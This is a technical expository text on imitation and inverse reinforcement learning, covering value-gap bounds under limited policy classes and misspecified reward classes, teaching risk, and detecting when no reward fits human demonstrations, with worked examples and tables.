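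An efficient algorithm therefore needs a further assumption. The one that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose concerns how much reward the limits of Π cost the learner. For a current policy and a reward r, let the advantage of an action be the extra total reward from taking it once and then returning to the current policy. The policy completeness error is

average over the expert's states of [highest advantage of any action] − highest average advantage that a policy in Π achieves in those states.

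The condition is that this error stays below a constant, whatever the horizon, for every current policy in Π and every reward in R. Call its largest value c. A car that cannot recognize gestures might wait at the junction until the road is clear. If R contains only rewards for safety and arrival, waiting may reduce the reward only slightly, and c can be small even though the car never acts like the human driver. If R also contains a reward for obeying gestures at once, c is larger. A narrower reward class therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy.

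Their algorithm, GUITAR, follows the adversarial loop but changes the policy step. Instead of always beginning at the start of the task, it places the learner in states from the recordings. In the theoretical version, it begins with the last step, finds a policy in Π that chooses good actions there, and works backwards. This avoids the search through a billion paths in the tree example, but it needs a simulator or another way to put the learner into a chosen state. With unlimited demonstrations and n rounds, the value gap is at most

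Hc + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is now the error of the policy step. More computation reduces the last two terms. For a million rewards, about 5,500 rounds bring the last one down to 0.05H. The first term is the price of the limited policy class, and no amount of data or computation removes it.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value gap can exceed the horizon H. The linear growth in H that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise for this term therefore doesn't make the bound informative by itself. The bound is informative only if c is well below 1 and ε is well below 1/H, which is a stronger requirement than the condition itself.

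The recorded states may also be the wrong ones to practise in. A humanoid robot that starts halfway through a backflip may learn to land it but never manage the take-off. It would do better to practise in states that the best policy in Π visits. The learner does not know this policy, but other data, such as recordings of a mediocre policy on the same robot, may cover its states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding such data can help, depending on how much there is and how often it includes the states that the best policy in Π visits most.

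They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version, a barrier in the learner's maze blocked the expert's path. Three adversarial methods used the same demonstrations and settings and differed only in where the learner began its practice runs: at the start of the maze, in the expert's states, or, for GUITAR, in states from additional data that the learner could reach. Other experiments changed the robot's dynamics. The researchers report that practising in states outside the expert's demonstrations improved performance when those states better covered what the learner could do. Part of GUITAR's advantage in the maze may come from the additional data, which the other two adversarial methods did not use, although one of the two cloning baselines also trained on it.

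## When the true reward lies outside the assumed class

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, but they still assume that the reward class contains the true reward r*. If it does not, the worst-case gap over the class no longer bounds the value gap, so a learner can do well under every reward in the class and still do badly at the task. How badly it does depends on how far r* is from the class and how much the learner's behavior differs from the expert's.

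### The price of a wrong class

Take any reward r in the class R. The value gap is linear in the reward, so it splits into the gap under r and a correction:

V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*) = [V(expert, r) − V(learner, r)] + Σ [e(h, s, a) − l(h, s, a)] · [r*(h, s, a) − r(h, s, a)].

The first part is at most the worst-case gap over R. For the correction, let m be the largest absolute difference between r* and r at any step, state and action. If r is the reward in R for which m is smallest, then m is the distance from the true reward to the class, and

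value gap ≤ worst-case gap over R + m · Σ |e(h, s, a) − l(h, s, a)|.

The absolute differences add up to at most 2 per step, so the last term is at most 2Hm.

A task with one step and two actions, a and b, can reach this limit. Suppose R contains only the reward that gives ½ to both actions, while the true reward gives ½ + m to a and ½ − m to b. If the expert always picks a and the learner always picks b, the gap under the class is zero and the true gap is 2m. More demonstrations would not move the learner toward a, because the only reward in R is the same for both actions.

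Some errors in the reward leave the correction at zero. For example, if r* is 0.3 higher than r everywhere, the positive and negative differences in occupancy cancel. The bound is only useful when m is small. Every reward between 0 and 1 is within ½ of the constant reward ½, and for m = ½ the term 2Hm equals H, which no value gap can exceed.

The other factor, Σ |e − l|, is twice the total variation distance between expert and learner, summed over the steps. It stays small if the learner copies the expert, whatever the reward class. If the distance is 0.01 per step, a wrong class adds at most 0.02m per step to the bound. A learner that only matches the expert's value under the rewards in R may behave quite differently from the expert, so this factor can be large.

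Abbeel and Ng also note that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features plus a residual, their learner's additional loss is at most proportional to the largest absolute residual. They don't give the constant, but the inequality above gives 2T, where T = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a residual of at most 0.01 can reduce total reward by 2 units, in a task where total reward cannot exceed 100. They call this a graceful degradation, which is fair for small residuals, but a learner can lose 50 units if a feature with a weight of 0.5 is missing.

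### A missing feature

Suppose the true reward for driving is the average of a speed score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, but the assumed class contains only the speed score. The expert averages 0.6 for speed and 0.9 for safety. The table compares four possible learners.

| Learner | Speed | Safety | Gap judged by speed alone | True value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
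| Fast and dangerous | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| As fast as the expert, but dangerous | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A little faster and just as safe | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Judged by speed alone, the fast and dangerous learner beats the expert by 0.3. But its true value is 0.5 and the expert's is 0.75, so it is worse by 0.25, a correction of 0.55. An algorithm that maximizes improvement within this class will select the dangerous learner over the one that is truly better than the expert. The third row shows that matching the expert's speed exactly is no safer.

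### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies linear rewards when the learner lacks some of the expert's features. The expert, called the teacher, scores each state s by weighting k features φ(s) with a vector w* of Euclidean length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the others.

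If Av = 0, two policies whose feature expectations differ by v look the same to the learner. The teaching risk is the most that such an invisible difference of length 1 can matter to the true reward:

ρ = max of w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

When A only drops features, ρ is the length of the part of w* on the dropped features. It is 0 if those features have no weight and 1 if they have all of it. It is also the Euclidean distance from w* to the nearest weights the learner can express, so it plays the same role as m in the inequality above.

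If the learner matches the expert on every feature it observes, the value gap is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the driving example, scaling w* to length 1 makes both weights 0.71, so ρ is 0.71 for a learner that observes only speed. The learner in the third row differs from the expert by 0.8 in safety, which gives a bound of 0.57. With the original weights of ½, the bound is 0.4, which equals that learner's actual value gap.

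In practice the match is approximate. If the visible feature expectations differ by less than ε, the gap is less than

ε/σ + ρW,

where W is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ corrects for the scale of A, and is 1 if A only drops features. The proof splits the difference between the two policies into a visible and an invisible part and bounds each separately. Better matching reduces ε, but it leaves the second term unchanged.

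Better demonstrations may not help either, and can even make the learner's worst case worse. In one of Haug and colleagues' examples, an agent moves left or right along five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling), and the learner sees only whether the agent is in the central cell. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. If the teacher demonstrates this policy, the learner may choose its mirror image, which visits the central cell just as often but alternates between the first two cells and earns −0.75. If the teacher demonstrates a worse policy, which alternates between the third and fourth cells, the mirror image earns −0.25.

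Haug and colleagues' remedy is to give the learner more features, for example by installing another sensor in a car. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher picks from a fixed list the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, and the learner then matches the expert's feature expectations again with the new feature included. Without the fixed list, the teacher would supply the true reward itself as a feature.

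The main experiments used grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, and learners with random worldviews. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. Performance was often high even when the risk was fairly large, so the bound is pessimistic. On a smaller grid with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually chose a feature for one of those cells first.

The researchers also compared three ways of choosing from 70 features, averaging the results over 100 random grids. TRGREEDY did much better than choosing at random. A method that simulated the learner's training with every remaining feature did slightly better still, but it was far slower and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

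Calculating the teaching risk requires the true weights, so a teacher can use it but the learner cannot. However, the expert's behavior can give the learner evidence of the risk. If the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a task with finitely many states and actions, this set generally has corners, so the result may not hold exactly, but it suggests looking for an expert who seems to make mistakes under all of those rewards.

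### Detecting that no reward fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this idea into a test. Their robot works with costs, which are weighted sums of known features. It assumes that a person chooses a path x with probability proportional to

e^(−β · cost of x).

The person chooses at random when β is 0 and nearly always chooses the path with the highest reward when β is large. Earlier methods usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer β together with the weights, and they call β the robot's situational confidence. The weight vector must have length 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every probability the same.

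For a given set of weights, the best-fitting β makes the model's average cost equal to the cost of the person's path. If that cost is no lower than a typical path's, the best fit is β = 0. A low β for one set of weights means only that those weights are wrong. But if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot concludes that no reward in its class explains the person's behaviour. It can then ask for clarification or disregard the input.

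In the first experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each path with 1,500 computer-generated ones.

| What people demonstrated | Was the feature in the class? | Result |
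|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high confidence for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some paths wrongly read as avoiding the laptop, with high confidence |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one path, correct from all 12 together |

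The third row shows the serious failure. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot had a convincing but wrong explanation. Other paths from there passed close to the laptop, and combining all 12 paths reduced the robot's confidence. The five-cell example has the same weakness, because any run of the optimal policy that begins in one of the three right-hand cells looks like a perfect attempt to stay out of the central cell.

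The fourth row shows that β can also be low when the reward class is correct. The optimal path under the table feature drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong reward class from a wrong model of how people choose.

They also tested the method on corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it works. The robot estimates β from how efficiently a push changes the features in its model. A push straight down brings the cup closer to the table efficiently, but a mostly sideways push does not, so the person was probably correcting something else. In recordings from 12 more people, the estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting.

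In a final study, 12 participants corrected either the height or the angle of the cup. One version of the robot learned from every push in full, and the other learned less from pushes that its reward class could not explain. When the class lacked the relevant feature, the second version could not learn that feature, but it avoided learning the wrong thing and ended up significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001). When the class contained the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

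### Misspecified reward classes in 2025 and 2026

The basic inequality still holds, but recent work shows other ways a wrong class can cause harm. Copying the expert, for example, protects a learner only if it can choose its policy independently of the class. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method, the learner must follow a policy that is best for some reward in the class. If the class contains only positive and negative multiples of speed, these policies drive fast, slowly or at random, and none of them may resemble the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that guarantees based on the distance between whole runs may then be vacuous. Their direct bound on the value gap does not cover a true reward outside the class.

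*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) considers classes that approximate value functions rather than rewards. If the class approximates every policy's value function to within some worst-case error, the bound grows by a term of the same order as that error. The paper describes even this assumption as too strong to be of much interest, and asks whether accuracy in the states and actions the expert visits would be enough.

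It is not enough for a reward class to match the true reward only in the states the expert visits. Suppose the expert's safety score is 0.9 in all of those states. Half the speed score plus 0.45 then equals the true reward exactly there. But under that formula, the dangerous learners in the table still score at least as well as the expert, because the formula is wrong in the states those learners visit.

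Kim and colleagues' learner starts with a broad class of rewards and discards those that conflict with the declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. The guarantees assume that these limits do not exclude the true reward. If someone declares a limit of 0.05 for a demonstrator whose true shortfall is 0.1, the learner discards the true reward, and no later demonstrator can bring it back. The set of remaining rewards would never become empty and reveal the mistake, because a constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal and is never discarded.

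### Choosing the size of the class

Adding rewards to a class can reduce its distance from the true reward but never increase it. However, the learner must then estimate the expert's value under more rewards. For an infinite class, Li and colleagues count only a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every reward in the class is close to one of them. Replacing a reward with its representative is itself a small misspecification, and the designer can control the resulting error.

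For a finite class in a one-step task where the learner knows how often each context occurs, the Hoeffding calculation and the misspecification inequality together give

value gap ≤ √(2 ln(2|R|/δ)/N) + 2m.

Suppose a designer can choose between classes of 10, 1,000 and a million rewards, whose distances from the true reward are 0.05, 0.02 and 0. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05.

| Demonstrations | 10 rewards, m = 0.05 | 1,000 rewards, m = 0.02 | 1 million rewards, m = 0 |
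|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With 200 demonstrations, the smallest class has the best bound, even though it does not contain the true reward. With 2,000 or more, the largest class has the best bound, because more demonstrations reduce the estimation error but not the 2m term. In practice, the designer does not know m and so cannot use the formula to pick the best class in advance.

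The case for a broad class is that a missing reward can do lasting harm without anyone noticing, while extra rewards often add little to the estimation term. Going from 10 rewards to a million multiplies that term by only about 1.7. Abbeel and Ng argue that linearity is a fairly mild assumption if the list of features is rich enough. Still, no practical list is certain to be complete, and Bobu and colleagues warn that even complex models may lack something a person cares about.

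Very broad classes, however, require many more demonstrations. For a scoring network with a million 32-bit weights, the same formula needs about 44 million demonstrations before the bound falls below 1, the largest possible gap. With a broad class, the designer also loses the guaranteed improvement that Syed and Schapire obtain from knowing the signs of the reward weights. In the broadest class, the learner has to copy the expert, so the designer could have used behaviour cloning from the start.

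A guarantee of improvement can still hold when the assumed class is slightly wrong. If the learner beats the expert by v under every reward in R, it also beats the expert under the true reward as long as v exceeds m · Σ |e − l|. The designer can make this condition more likely to hold by limiting how far the learner may depart from the expert's behaviour, but this reduces the possible improvement.

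Another advantage of narrow classes is that their failures are easier to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that in an expressive class some reward will probably explain any single demonstration, so the learner may mistake a wrong class for a little noise in the person's behaviour. Detecting the error then takes many varied demonstrations. They suggest starting with a simple class and switching to a more expressive one when confidence is low for all weights. Haug and colleagues also begin with a narrow class and add features, whereas Kim and colleagues begin with a broad one and remove rewards. A learner with an unnecessary feature needs some extra demonstrations, but one that removes the true reward by mistake is left with a permanently wrong class.
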